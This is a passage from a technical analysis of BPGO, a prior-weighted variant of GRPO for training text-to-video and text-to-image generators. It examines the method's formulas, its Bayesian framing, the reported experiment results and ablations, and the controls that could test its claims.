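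The weighting changes the balance between prompts. With $\alpha=0.5$, one group can have up to three times the weight of another. The weighting has much less effect if every group in a batch has the same weight, because AdamW, the optimiser Liu and colleagues use, largely cancels a constant rescaling of the gradient. This could happen with a fixed prior if the generator improved on nearly every prompt, since all the weights would then approach 1.5. The running mean avoids this by moving with the rewards.

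(The preprint's pseudocode, read literally, applies the weight twice, which would turn 1.23 and 0.77 into 1.52 and 0.59. The formula for the overall loss applies it once, so the pseudocode probably contains a slip.)

### Splitting a group at the prior

The group weight can't help with near-ties, because it leaves the differences within a group alone. For those, BPGO has a second component, Contrastive Reward Transformation (CRT). It replaces each reward $R$ with

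$$\tilde R=\Big[\lambda\,(R-R_{\text{prior}})+\mathbf 1\{R>R_{\text{prior}}\}\Big]\,e^{R},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the reward exceeds the prior and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. GRPO then computes a second set of advantages from the new rewards.

Liu and colleagues say that the transformation expands confident deviations from the prior and compresses ambiguous scores. The abstract of the CVPR version repeats the claim. A group of four videos with rewards of 2.60, 2.68, 2.70 and 2.72 shows what the formula does. The table gives their advantages before and after the transformation, for several values of the prior and $\lambda$:

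| Advantage of the video with reward | 2.60 | 2.68 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −1.65 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Prior 2.69, $\lambda=1$ | −1.07 | −0.93 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Prior 2.69, $\lambda=10$ | −1.36 | −0.54 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| Prior 2.69, $\lambda=100$ | −1.60 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| Prior 2.71, $\lambda=1$ | −0.69 | −0.54 | −0.50 | 1.73 |
| Prior 2.80, $\lambda=1$ | −1.63 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 1.03 |

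In the second row, the prior lies between 2.68 and 2.70. By the method's logic, these two scores should be the most ambiguous because they are closest to the prior, but the transformation widens the gap between them from 0.44 to 1.89. It also shrinks the gap between 2.60 and 2.68, originally the largest between neighbouring scores, from 1.76 to 0.13. The result is close to a pass/fail reward with the prior as the pass mark.

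The indicator causes this, because the transformed reward is close to zero just below the prior and close to $e^{R_{\text{prior}}}$ just above it. Crossing the prior therefore adds about as much as a lead of $1/\lambda$ would add through the first term. With $\lambda=1$ that is a full point, which is more than the whole range of about 2.3 to 3.1 that Liu and colleagues plot for their text-to-video rewards. With $\lambda=100$ it is only 0.01, and the advantages return almost to their original values. Even then, scores near the prior are not usefully compressed relative to the others. The preprint doesn't give a value for $\lambda$ either, so how strong the effect was in the experiments is unknown.

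The position of the prior matters as much. Moving it from 2.69 to 2.71 changes the third video's advantage from 0.96 to −0.50, although its reward stays the same. If the prior is above or below all four rewards, the indicator is the same for every video and the transformation has very little effect, as the last row shows.

Small errors in the reward have a similar effect. Suppose the reward model overrates the second video, giving it 2.70 instead of 2.68. Its ordinary advantage rises from 0.11 to 0.43. With a prior of 2.69 and $\lambda=1$, its transformed advantage rises from −0.93 to 0.55, a change more than four times as large. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the stretching amplifies noise along with useful differences, which is one reason they combine it with the group weight.

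### When a worse score earns a higher reward

The factor $e^R$ barely matters for video rewards in this range, since $e^{2.72}$ is only 13% larger than $e^{2.60}$. For reward models with a wider range, it can reverse the order of the outputs. Below the prior, the slope of the transformed reward is

$$\frac{d\tilde R}{dR}=\lambda\,e^{R}\,(1+R-R_{\text{prior}}),$$

which is negative when the reward is more than one point below the prior. From there down, a lower score produces a higher transformed reward.

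With a prior of 10 and $\lambda=1$, three images with rewards of 7, 9 and 11 get transformed rewards of about −3,290, −8,103 and 119,748. The image that scored 9 now ranks last. Its advantage is −0.75, compared with −0.67 for the image that scored 7, so training discourages the higher-scoring image of the two more strongly.

This reversal can't happen with HPSv2 or with the text-to-video rewards, whose full range is less than a point. But Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment with HPSv3 as the reward. Average scores rose from about 5 to almost 14, so gaps of more than a point from the prior must have been common. Unless the code rescales the rewards first, some images in that experiment had their order reversed.

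### Combining the two losses

BPGO doesn't replace the original rewards with the transformed ones. It trains on both, averaging over the $N$ groups in a batch:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{BPGO}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,w_i\,\mathcal L_{\text{GRPO}}(R_i)+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{GRPO}}(\tilde R_i)\Big].$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the transformed loss. It is unrelated to the KL penalty, which BPGO omits, following DanceGRPO. The group weight applies only to the first loss, so a low-scoring group still contributes its transformed rewards at full strength.

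Before clipping takes effect, the two losses act like a single advantage, $w_iA+\beta\tilde A$. The four videos have a mean reward of 2.675, slightly below the prior of 2.69, so with $\alpha=0.5$ and $k=10$ their group weight is 0.96. With $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.3$, one of the values Liu and colleagues tested, the combined advantages are −1.90, −0.17, 0.82 and 1.26. BPGO therefore makes the second video slightly less likely, whereas ordinary GRPO would have made it slightly more likely.

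Liu and colleagues write that the prior is only auxiliary regularisation and doesn't alter the main direction of GRPO. This is true of the group weight within a single group, but across a batch, changing the weights usually changes the direction of the groups' summed update. The transformed loss can also change the direction within a group, as it does for the second video.

### A high reward is not a certain reward

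The group weight depends only on the group's mean reward, which measures how well the generator did according to the reward model. The mean doesn't measure whether the reward model is right, and it can be an unreliable sign of that in several ways.

A difficult prompt can have low but accurate scores. One of the test prompts asks for "Seven people on a biking trip in front of a large city." Suppose 11 of the 12 images in a group show the wrong number of people and get the same low score, while one shows seven people and scores higher. The reward model has ranked the images perfectly, and the generator could learn a lot from this group. The correct image has an advantage of 3.32, but if the group's low mean score gives the group a weight of 0.77, that advantage falls to 2.55.

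Reward hacking causes the opposite error. When the generator exploits a weakness of the reward model, such as HPSv2's high scores for oversaturated images, the group's mean reward can easily exceed the prior, and BPGO then gives that group more weight. Using a running mean as the prior offers some protection, because widespread hacking raises the prior too, but the prompts on which hacking works best will still score above average.

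A group can also get a high weight when its prompt has many valid outputs. For "a dog running on a beach", a good generator may produce eight suitable pictures, all with high and nearly equal scores. BPGO is meant to correct how GRPO treats such near-ties, but the group's high mean gives them even more influence. Two groups with equal means get the same weight, even if one has a spread of 0.001 and the other has a spread of 0.1.

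Descriptions of BPGO don't always match its formula. *TeleBoost* (2026), which includes BPGO in a larger framework for training video generators, says that groups with "clear, low-variance signals are up-weighted", but the published weight has no variance term. Adding one would not necessarily help, because low variance could mean either that the reward model's errors are small, which is a reason to trust the rewards, or just that the rewards in a group are nearly tied. The paper's abstract says that BPGO emphasises groups that are consistent with the prior. A weight for consistency would be highest when the group's mean equals the prior, but BPGO's weight keeps rising as the mean moves above it.

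### The case for trusting high scores

Liu and colleagues defend the weight as a form of curriculum learning, in which a model learns from easier examples before harder ones. They argue that groups the generator has "mastered" provide directions worth reinforcing, while groups it struggles with may contribute mostly noise. They also cite research on language models in which reweighting groups by difficulty improved GRPO.

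The argument has some force early in training. If none of the outputs resembles what the prompt describes, the differences between their scores may reflect background details, so it could make sense to spend less effort on such prompts. But a curriculum normally moves on to the harder examples, and BPGO has no schedule for doing so. A prompt gains weight only if its rewards rise relative to the prior, and the prompts that need the most improvement get the weakest updates.

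Liu and colleagues also compare high-scoring groups to the well-separated pairs that help in contrastive learning. The comparison fits poorly because separation depends on the differences within a group, and a group can have a high mean score with no separation.

The defence depends on the prior and is most convincing for text-to-video, where the prior is the starting model's reward on the same prompt. A difficult prompt also had low rewards before training, so its group will be close to its prior and have a weight near 1. The same is true of a prompt whose wording lowers every score by half a point, because the group's rewards and the prior shift equally. A group above this prior shows that the generator has improved on that prompt, at least according to the reward model, but hacked scores still get extra weight.

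This prior needs enough videos to be accurate. Suppose the rewards for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the generator hasn't changed. If the prior comes from a single video and the group has eight, the difference between the prior and the group's mean reward has a standard deviation of about 0.053 from chance alone. With $k=10$, a typical deviation then moves the weight to about 0.87 or 1.13. Using eight videos for the prior would roughly halve the effect.

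The defence is weakest for the running mean, which compares each prompt with an average over other prompts. A low group mean can result from a harder prompt, from wording that the reward model scores lower, or from poor images. Bradley-Terry scores aren't comparable across prompts, so this average is a doubtful standard. The first-frame prior is in between. It belongs to the same example as the video, but it measures how much of the text a still frame shows, not how difficult the rest will be to generate.

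Researchers could test the assumption directly by sorting groups by their distance from the prior and having people compare pairs of outputs within each group. If the reward model's rankings matched people's choices more often in the groups above the prior, the weight would be tracking reliability. The reported correlation between priors and rewards doesn't test this, because it involves no human judgements.

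### How Bayesian is it?

Liu and colleagues describe the weight as a Bayesian update gain and compare the method to empirical Bayes. In Bayesian inference, a prior is a probability distribution over something unknown, such as the true average quality of a generator's outputs for a prompt. A likelihood gives the probability of the observed rewards for each possible value of that unknown. Combining the two produces an updated distribution, the posterior. BPGO's prior is a single number rather than a distribution, and the method has no likelihood, so it cannot compute a posterior.

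In empirical Bayes, researchers estimate the prior distribution from the data instead of fixing it in advance. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EBPO*, do this with GRPO for language models, using pass/fail rewards. They assume that the true success rates of different prompts follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_{\text{glob}}$ and variance $\tau^2$. The success rate observed in a group of $G$ attempts, $\mu_{\text{group}}$, is a noisy measurement of the true rate for that prompt, with variance $\sigma^2/G$. The posterior mean is then

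$$V=(1-S)\,\mu_{\text{group}}+S\,\mu_{\text{glob}},\qquad S=\frac{\sigma^2/G}{\sigma^2/G+\tau^2}.$$

Han and colleagues subtract $V$ from each reward instead of the group's own mean. The formula pulls the group's mean towards the overall mean, and pulls harder when the group provides less information. With $\sigma^2=0.15$ and $\tau^2=0.10$, the shrinkage factor $S$ is about 0.16 for a group of 8 and 0.09 for a group of 16. BPGO would give both groups the same weight if their means were equal.

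The two methods also differ when every attempt fails. Such a group gives ordinary GRPO no learning signal. If the overall success rate is 0.5 and $S=0.16$, EBPO subtracts about 0.08 from each reward of zero, so every failure has a small negative advantage before normalisation. BPGO multiplies the group's loss by a weight, so a loss of zero stays zero. Liu and colleagues say their group-level step corresponds to adjusting a posterior mean and regularises group statistics towards the prior, but the published formula does not change the group's mean.

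The term "empirical Bayes" fits the running mean best, because the running mean, like $\mu_{\text{glob}}$, is an average estimated from many prompts during training. But the argument about reliability is weakest for this prior. The running mean also supplies only the centre of a prior distribution, and shrinkage needs the two variances as well.

EBPO itself would not solve the problem of uncertain rewards. Han and colleagues keep running estimates of both variances throughout training, so every prompt in a step has nearly the same shrinkage factor, and the formula doesn't single out prompts with unreliable rewards. Its within-group variance also measures how much the attempts differ, not how often the checker is wrong. Ignoring the checker's errors is reasonable for mathematical answers, which a program can check, but less so for pictures.

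If the error variance of each group's rewards were known, a natural choice of weight would be

$$w_i\propto\frac{1}{v_i},$$

where $v_i$ is that variance. Statisticians use this rule to average independent measurements of the same quantity. For groups from different prompts it would only be a rule of thumb, because each group's update points in its own direction. Still, a group with an error variance of 0.01 would have four times the weight of a group with 0.04, whatever their mean rewards. The prompt about seven cyclists would keep its full influence if the reward model scored it accurately, and a high score would earn no extra weight by being high.

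BPGO does not estimate $v_i$. A learned variance like SURE's could provide an estimate, but it would require a new reward model. Even then, a reward model that consistently prefers saturated colours could have a small variance and receive a large weight.

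## What do the experiments with a prior anchor show?

On each of their three tasks, Liu and colleagues compared BPGO with the generator before reinforcement learning and with ordinary GRPO, using their own implementation of DanceGRPO for the latter. Every run lasted 200 steps, with groups of 8 for video and 12 for images. For video, they trained on 10,000 stock clips with machine-written captions and tested on 100 more. For images, they trained on DanceGRPO's training prompts and tested on 3,200 prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark.

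For video, the generators were Wan2.1 and Wan2.2, and VideoAlign's scores were held out:

| Video | VideoCLIP-XL (trained on) | VideoAlign text alignment | VideoAlign overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video: before training | 2.6563 | 1.0638 | 0.0939 |
| Text-to-video: GRPO | 2.6714 | 0.8984 | −0.5411 |
| Text-to-video: BPGO | 2.6788 | 1.1193 | −0.0478 |
| Image-to-video: before training | 2.6726 | 1.0633 | −0.7623 |
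| Image-to-video: GRPO | 2.0713 | 0.2307 | −1.8932 |
| Image-to-video: BPGO | 2.6855 | 1.0589 | −1.0491 |

For images, the generator was FLUX, with PickScore and ImageReward held out:

| Images | HPSv2 (trained on) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2398 | 0.2270 | 1.1482 |
| GRPO | 0.2564 | 0.2242 | 1.0607 |
| BPGO | 0.2434 | 0.2288 | 1.2136 |

BPGO beat GRPO on eight of the nine scores but beat the starting model on only six, although the preprint claims consistent improvements over both.

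### Video: mostly less damage

In text-to-video, GRPO lowered both held-out scores, text alignment and VideoAlign's overall score, which combines text alignment with visual and motion quality. BPGO raised text alignment slightly above its starting value and avoided about 78% of GRPO's drop in the overall score. Since the overall score still fell while text alignment rose, visual quality, motion quality or both must have fallen under BPGO.

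Liu and colleagues describe BPGO's text alignment score as a 24.6% improvement over GRPO's. The improvement over the starting model is 5.2%. Neither percentage means much, because scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero.

The differences in the trained reward are small enough to be due to chance. BPGO leads GRPO by 0.0074 and the starting model by 0.0225, while the difference between two generators' averages over the 100 test prompts has an estimated standard error of about 0.014. This estimate uses a standard deviation of roughly 0.13, which is suggested by the range of VideoCLIP-XL rewards during training (about 2.3 to 3.1). It also assumes that each generator makes one video per prompt and that two generators' rewards on the same prompts have a correlation of 0.438, the figure Liu and colleagues give for the priors and the training rewards.

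In image-to-video, GRPO collapsed. The optimisation itself failed, and this was not reward hacking, because the reward GRPO was maximising fell by 0.60. A smaller learning rate or another random seed might have prevented it. BPGO avoided the collapse, which is useful, but its scores stayed close to the base model's. They were slightly higher on VideoCLIP-XL, almost equal on text alignment and lower overall. In discussing this task, the preprint compares BPGO's VideoCLIP-XL score with the base model's, but in discussing text-to-video, it compares BPGO with GRPO.

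### Images: better judgement or weaker training?

In the image experiments, GRPO raised HPSv2 and lowered both held-out scores, while BPGO raised all three. This could mean that BPGO resists reward hacking, but it may also be because BPGO achieved only about a fifth of GRPO's gain on HPSv2. Held-out scores often improve early in training and decline later, as the generator begins to exploit the reward model. A GRPO run stopped when it reached BPGO's HPSv2 score of 0.2434 might therefore have had equally good held-out scores.

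A KL penalty also restrains training, and it can produce a similar pattern without estimating which rewards are reliable. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) lists results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore with Flow-GRPO. Adding a KL penalty lowered PickScore from 23.41 to 23.31 and raised ImageReward from 1.24 to 1.28, but it also lowered the aesthetic score from 6.15 to 5.92.

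However, weaker training can't easily explain two of the other image results. When Liu and colleagues used only BPGO's reward transformation, without the group weight, HPSv2 reached 0.2562, almost the same as GRPO's 0.2564. ImageReward was 1.2375, compared with GRPO's 1.0607, and PickScore was 0.2273, compared with 0.2242. The test used 3,200 prompts, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain an ImageReward difference that large.

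The second result comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, trained on HPSv3:

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPSv3 (trained on) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.9012 | 20.6692 | 0.1058 |
| GRPO | 13.7177 | 21.5390 | 0.7957 |
| BPGO | 13.8293 | 21.6586 | 0.9274 |

Here BPGO improved the trained reward slightly more than GRPO did and also had higher held-out scores. This is the strongest result for the complete method, although BPGO and GRPO were each run only once. It is also surprising, because the published transformation can reverse the order of images when scores range as widely as HPSv3's do.

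A further comparison used FLUX with PickScore as the reward and Flow-GRPO as the baseline. PickScore barely changed in either run, going from 21.7268 to 21.7192 with Flow-GRPO and to 21.7397 with BPGO, so the comparison is weak evidence about either method. In the experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO raised the same score by about a point.

### Separating the two components

Liu and colleagues also tested BPGO's group weight and its reward transformation separately:

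| | Trained reward | Text alignment or PickScore | VideoAlign overall or ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video: group weight | 2.7042 | 1.2327 | −0.4838 |
| Text-to-video: transformation | 2.6844 | 1.1751 | 0.0876 |
| Text-to-video: both | 2.6788 | 1.1193 | −0.0478 |
| Image-to-video: group weight | 2.6681 | 1.0361 | −0.8429 |
| Image-to-video: transformation | 2.0682 | 0.2162 | −1.6573 |
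| Image-to-video: both | 2.6855 | 1.0589 | −1.0491 |
| Images: group weight | 0.2578 | 0.2244 | 1.0788 |
| Images: transformation | 0.2562 | 0.2273 | 1.2375 |
| Images: both | 0.2434 | 0.2288 | 1.2136 |

The paper states that combining the transformation with the group weight achieves the best results on most metrics, but in its table the combination is best on three of nine. In text-to-video, the transformation alone did better than the combination on all three scores, and the group weight alone did better on two.

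The components also seem to work differently across tasks. For images, the group weight alone gave almost the same scores as GRPO, so the held-out gains came with the transformation. For image-to-video, the transformation alone collapsed to nearly the same scores as GRPO, while the group weight alone did not.

The group weight may have prevented the collapse without identifying reliable rewards. If the generator starts to fail, its rewards fall below the fixed prior, which shrinks the weights and weakens the updates. AdamW largely cancels a constant weight, but it scales each update by an average over past gradients, so it doesn't fully cancel a weight that drops partway through a run. The group weight would then slow the failure, and a lower learning rate could have had much the same effect.

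For images, each component alone raised HPSv2 by about as much as GRPO did, but most of that gain disappeared when the two were combined. The components might interfere with each other, or the combined run might have scored lower by chance.

The published figures for the components are also not fully consistent. According to the preprint, the group weight raises text alignment above GRPO by 0.1491 in text-to-video and 0.1675 in image-to-video, but the tables imply increases of 0.3343 and 0.8054.

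### How much do results vary between runs?

Liu and colleagues report one result for each setting, with no repeated runs. Their test of $\alpha$, which sets how far the group weight can move from 1, gives an indirect idea of the variation. The row for 0.5 repeats the text-to-video result for the group weight alone, so the test evidently left out the transformation. Ordinary GRPO corresponds to $\alpha=0$:

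| Text-to-video, $\alpha$ | Range of weights | Text alignment | VideoAlign overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 1 | 0.8984 | −0.5411 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 1.1866 | 0.0386 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.2327 | −0.4838 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.7 | 1.1161 | 0.0979 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 1.0334 | −0.0120 |

The paper describes a clear peak at 0.5. Text alignment is highest at that setting, but the overall score is by far the lowest of the four tested.

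The result at $\alpha = 0.1$ is the most revealing because no group's weight changed by more than 10%. This run was almost ordinary GRPO, yet it scored 0.29 higher than GRPO on text alignment and 0.58 higher overall. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 then added only 0.05 to text alignment and removed nearly all of the overall gain. The simplest explanation is that runs with nearly identical settings can get very different scores, although training could also have amplified the small change in weights. If scores do vary this much between runs, the full method's lead of 0.22 over GRPO on text alignment could also be chance.

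A second sensitivity test, in the supplement, supports the same conclusion. The full method with $\alpha=0.5$ and a transformation strength of $\beta=0.3$ had a text-alignment score of 0.7642 and an overall score of −1.0825. Without the group weight, the scores were 0.8645 and −0.8923. The supplement doesn't specify which video task this was, but both starting models had text alignment above 1.06 and better overall scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that performance is comparable across settings and that training remains stable, but a stable reward curve evidently didn't guarantee good held-out scores.

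The claim that BPGO converges faster is also based on the reward curves. In text-to-video, its reward rose more steeply than GRPO's and oscillated less. This is evidence from one pair of runs that BPGO optimises the reward faster, but the reward is the VideoCLIP-XL score, which can rise while the videos get worse.

### A second benchmark for video

Liu and colleagues also tested their text-to-video generators on nine dimensions of VBench, though without a row for the starting model. *TeleBoost* provides VBench scores for Wan2.1-1.3B from a separate experiment. The first column below gives these scores, on a scale of 0 to 100:

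| VBench | Before training (separate test) | GRPO | Group weight | Transformation | BPGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object class | 74.84 | 68.75 | 49.02 | 54.34 | 68.99 |
| Multiple objects | 59.14 | 21.11 | 10.21 | 24.85 | 27.36 |
| Human action | 74.00 | 61.00 | 55.80 | 63.00 | 65.00 |
| Colour | 84.15 | 84.08 | 81.27 | 82.18 | 85.94 |
| Scene | 22.38 | 16.28 | 13.02 | 22.78 | 22.53 |
| Temporal style | 23.29 | 22.85 | 23.86 | 22.52 | 23.42 |
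| Overall consistency | 23.63 | 21.79 | 23.06 | 22.64 | 23.01 |
| Appearance style | 20.41 | 20.00 | 20.66 | 19.12 | 19.64 |
| Spatial relationship | 68.08 | 33.20 | 25.65 | 29.00 | 29.07 |

BPGO scored higher than GRPO on seven dimensions and lower on two. It was 6 points ahead on scenes with multiple objects and 4 points behind on spatial relationships. According to the supplement, BPGO was the best of the four trained versions on four dimensions. *TeleBoost* repeats the comparison and reports that BPGO was best on six.

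The version with only the group weight had the highest VideoCLIP-XL and text-alignment scores of any text-to-video version in the main ablation. But on VBench it was the worst at drawing the requested object, several objects together, or objects in the right positions. VBench uses different prompts, which may explain part of the conflict, but at least one of the two benchmarks must be a misleading measure of how well the videos match their prompts in general.

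If the first column is comparable with the others, training on VideoCLIP-XL more than halved the scores for multiple objects and spatial relationships, with or without BPGO. Differences in the checkpoint or sampling settings could also explain a gap that large. *TeleBoost* includes a DanceGRPO run on a generator of the same size, with VideoAlign as the reward, which scored 57.54 on multiple objects and 62.89 on spatial relationships, so GRPO doesn't always do this kind of damage. Testing the starting model under the same conditions would show whether using VideoCLIP-XL as the reward caused the gap.

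### A noisy prior

To test how much BPGO depends on an accurate prior, Liu and colleagues added artificial noise to the text-to-video priors:

| | No noise | 20% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCLIP-XL (trained on) | 2.6788 | 2.6590 | 2.6603 |
| Text alignment | 1.1193 | 0.9294 | 0.9052 |
| VideoAlign overall | −0.0478 | −0.3479 | −0.7993 |

The BPGO paper concludes that the method remains stable and competitive when the prior is noisy. Training didn't collapse, but 20% noise removed about 86% of BPGO's lead over GRPO on text alignment and left the generator below its starting value. The reward used in training was also lower than with GRPO. At 80% noise, the overall score fell below GRPO's −0.5411 as well, so a bad prior may be worse than none.

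The same results could support BPGO's central idea. If the method worked only by weakening or disturbing the updates, the accuracy of the prior wouldn't matter much. The supplement doesn't define the percentages, but if 20% means a fifth of the prior's value, the noise is around 0.5. That is larger than most differences between rewards in this task, so the weights would be close to random. The drop would then suggest that the prior carries useful information. Variation between runs is again a problem, since the 0.19 drop in text alignment is smaller than the unexplained jump between $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=0.1$.

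Even without added noise, the prior's correlation with rewards is only 0.438, so it accounts for about 19% of their variance. Some of the remaining variance will come from chance differences between videos generated from the same prompt.

### What people preferred

People compared 100 pairs of text-to-video results from BPGO and GRPO:

| | BPGO better | Tie | GRPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 34 | 48 | 18 |
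| Text alignment | 27 | 56 | 17 |

Liu and colleagues call this a clear human preference. They don't report a significance test, but the published counts are enough for a sign test, which ignores ties and calculates the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. That probability is about 4% for overall quality (34 wins in 52 untied pairs) and about 17% for text alignment (27 wins in 44).

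The evidence for better quality is therefore moderate, and it would not be significant at the usual 5% level after a standard correction for testing two outcomes. The evidence for better text alignment, which BPGO was designed to improve, is weak. With so few pairs, a study could easily miss a real advantage of this size. If BPGO truly wins 61% of decisive comparisons and 56% of pairs are ties, about 340 pairs would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage.

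The comparison also doesn't include the original generator. GRPO had lowered VideoAlign's overall score considerably, so people could prefer BPGO's videos to GRPO's and still like the original generator's best. Adding the original generator to the study would have required no further training.

### Controls that would settle the question

BPGO could do better than GRPO because it identifies reliable rewards, because it changes the generator less, or because its runs happened to turn out well. A few inexpensive experiments could distinguish between these explanations.

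Researchers could compare the methods at the same proxy reward. GRPO's HPSv2 score rose from 0.2398 to 0.2564, so an intermediate checkpoint should have come close to BPGO's final 0.2434. If the held-out scores at that checkpoint matched BPGO's, stopping early would be the simpler solution. *iADD* (2026), a paper on alignment and diversity in diffusion models, uses a similar design. It measures each method's diversity at a fixed reward of 0.38 and its reward at a fixed diversity of 1.285, so a method can't look better just because it trained less.

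Two generators can reach the same proxy reward even if one has drifted further from the starting model. Comparing the methods at the same KL divergence from that model would account for this. Neither BPGO nor its GRPO baseline has a KL penalty, so ordinary GRPO with a small penalty would be a natural third run to compare. He and colleagues note that earlier methods already use such a penalty against reward hacking. *iADD* reports that a KL penalty reduced reward hacking but didn't match its own method, so the outcome isn't obvious.

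For image-to-video, the most useful control is a GRPO run with a lower learning rate. GRPO's collapse shows that its settings were too aggressive for this generator, at least in that run. If GRPO with half the learning rate also stayed near the starting model, the result would no longer favour BPGO.

None of these controls tests whether BPGO gives more weight to the right groups. To test this, researchers could compute the weights as usual and then shuffle them among the groups in each batch. Shuffling keeps the size and spread of the weights but breaks their connection with the prior. If the shuffled version did as well, the benefit couldn't depend on which groups get more weight. Shuffling would also be a cleaner test than adding noise to the prior, because noise changes both the spread of the weights and the transformation.

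All of these comparisons need several seeds. Three runs each of GRPO, BPGO and the version with $\alpha=0.1$ would show whether text alignment often differs by 0.2 or 0.3 between runs of the same method.

### Replications

BPGO doesn't seem to have been independently replicated as of October 2026. *TeleBoost* uses the method, but the two projects share several members. It reprints BPGO's exact results for both video tasks, along with the human comparison of 100 pairs. It reports a test set of 1,000 samples, whereas the supplement reports 100.

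*TeleBoost* adds one held-out metric, the similarity between text and video as measured by Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a network that represents both in the same form. In text-to-video, the scores were 0.6741 before training, 0.6722 with GRPO and 0.6754 with BPGO. In image-to-video, they were 0.6885, 0.4513 and 0.6890, in the same order. BPGO scored highest in both, but its largest improvement over a starting model was 0.0013.

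*TeleBoost* also reports a new human study, in which people preferred its final generator to Wan2.2-14B in 71% of decisive comparisons. Besides BPGO, that generator's training included supervised fine-tuning, other changes to GRPO and a later stage of training on preference pairs. *TeleBoost* doesn't report a version of the full system without BPGO, so the study can't show how much BPGO contributed.
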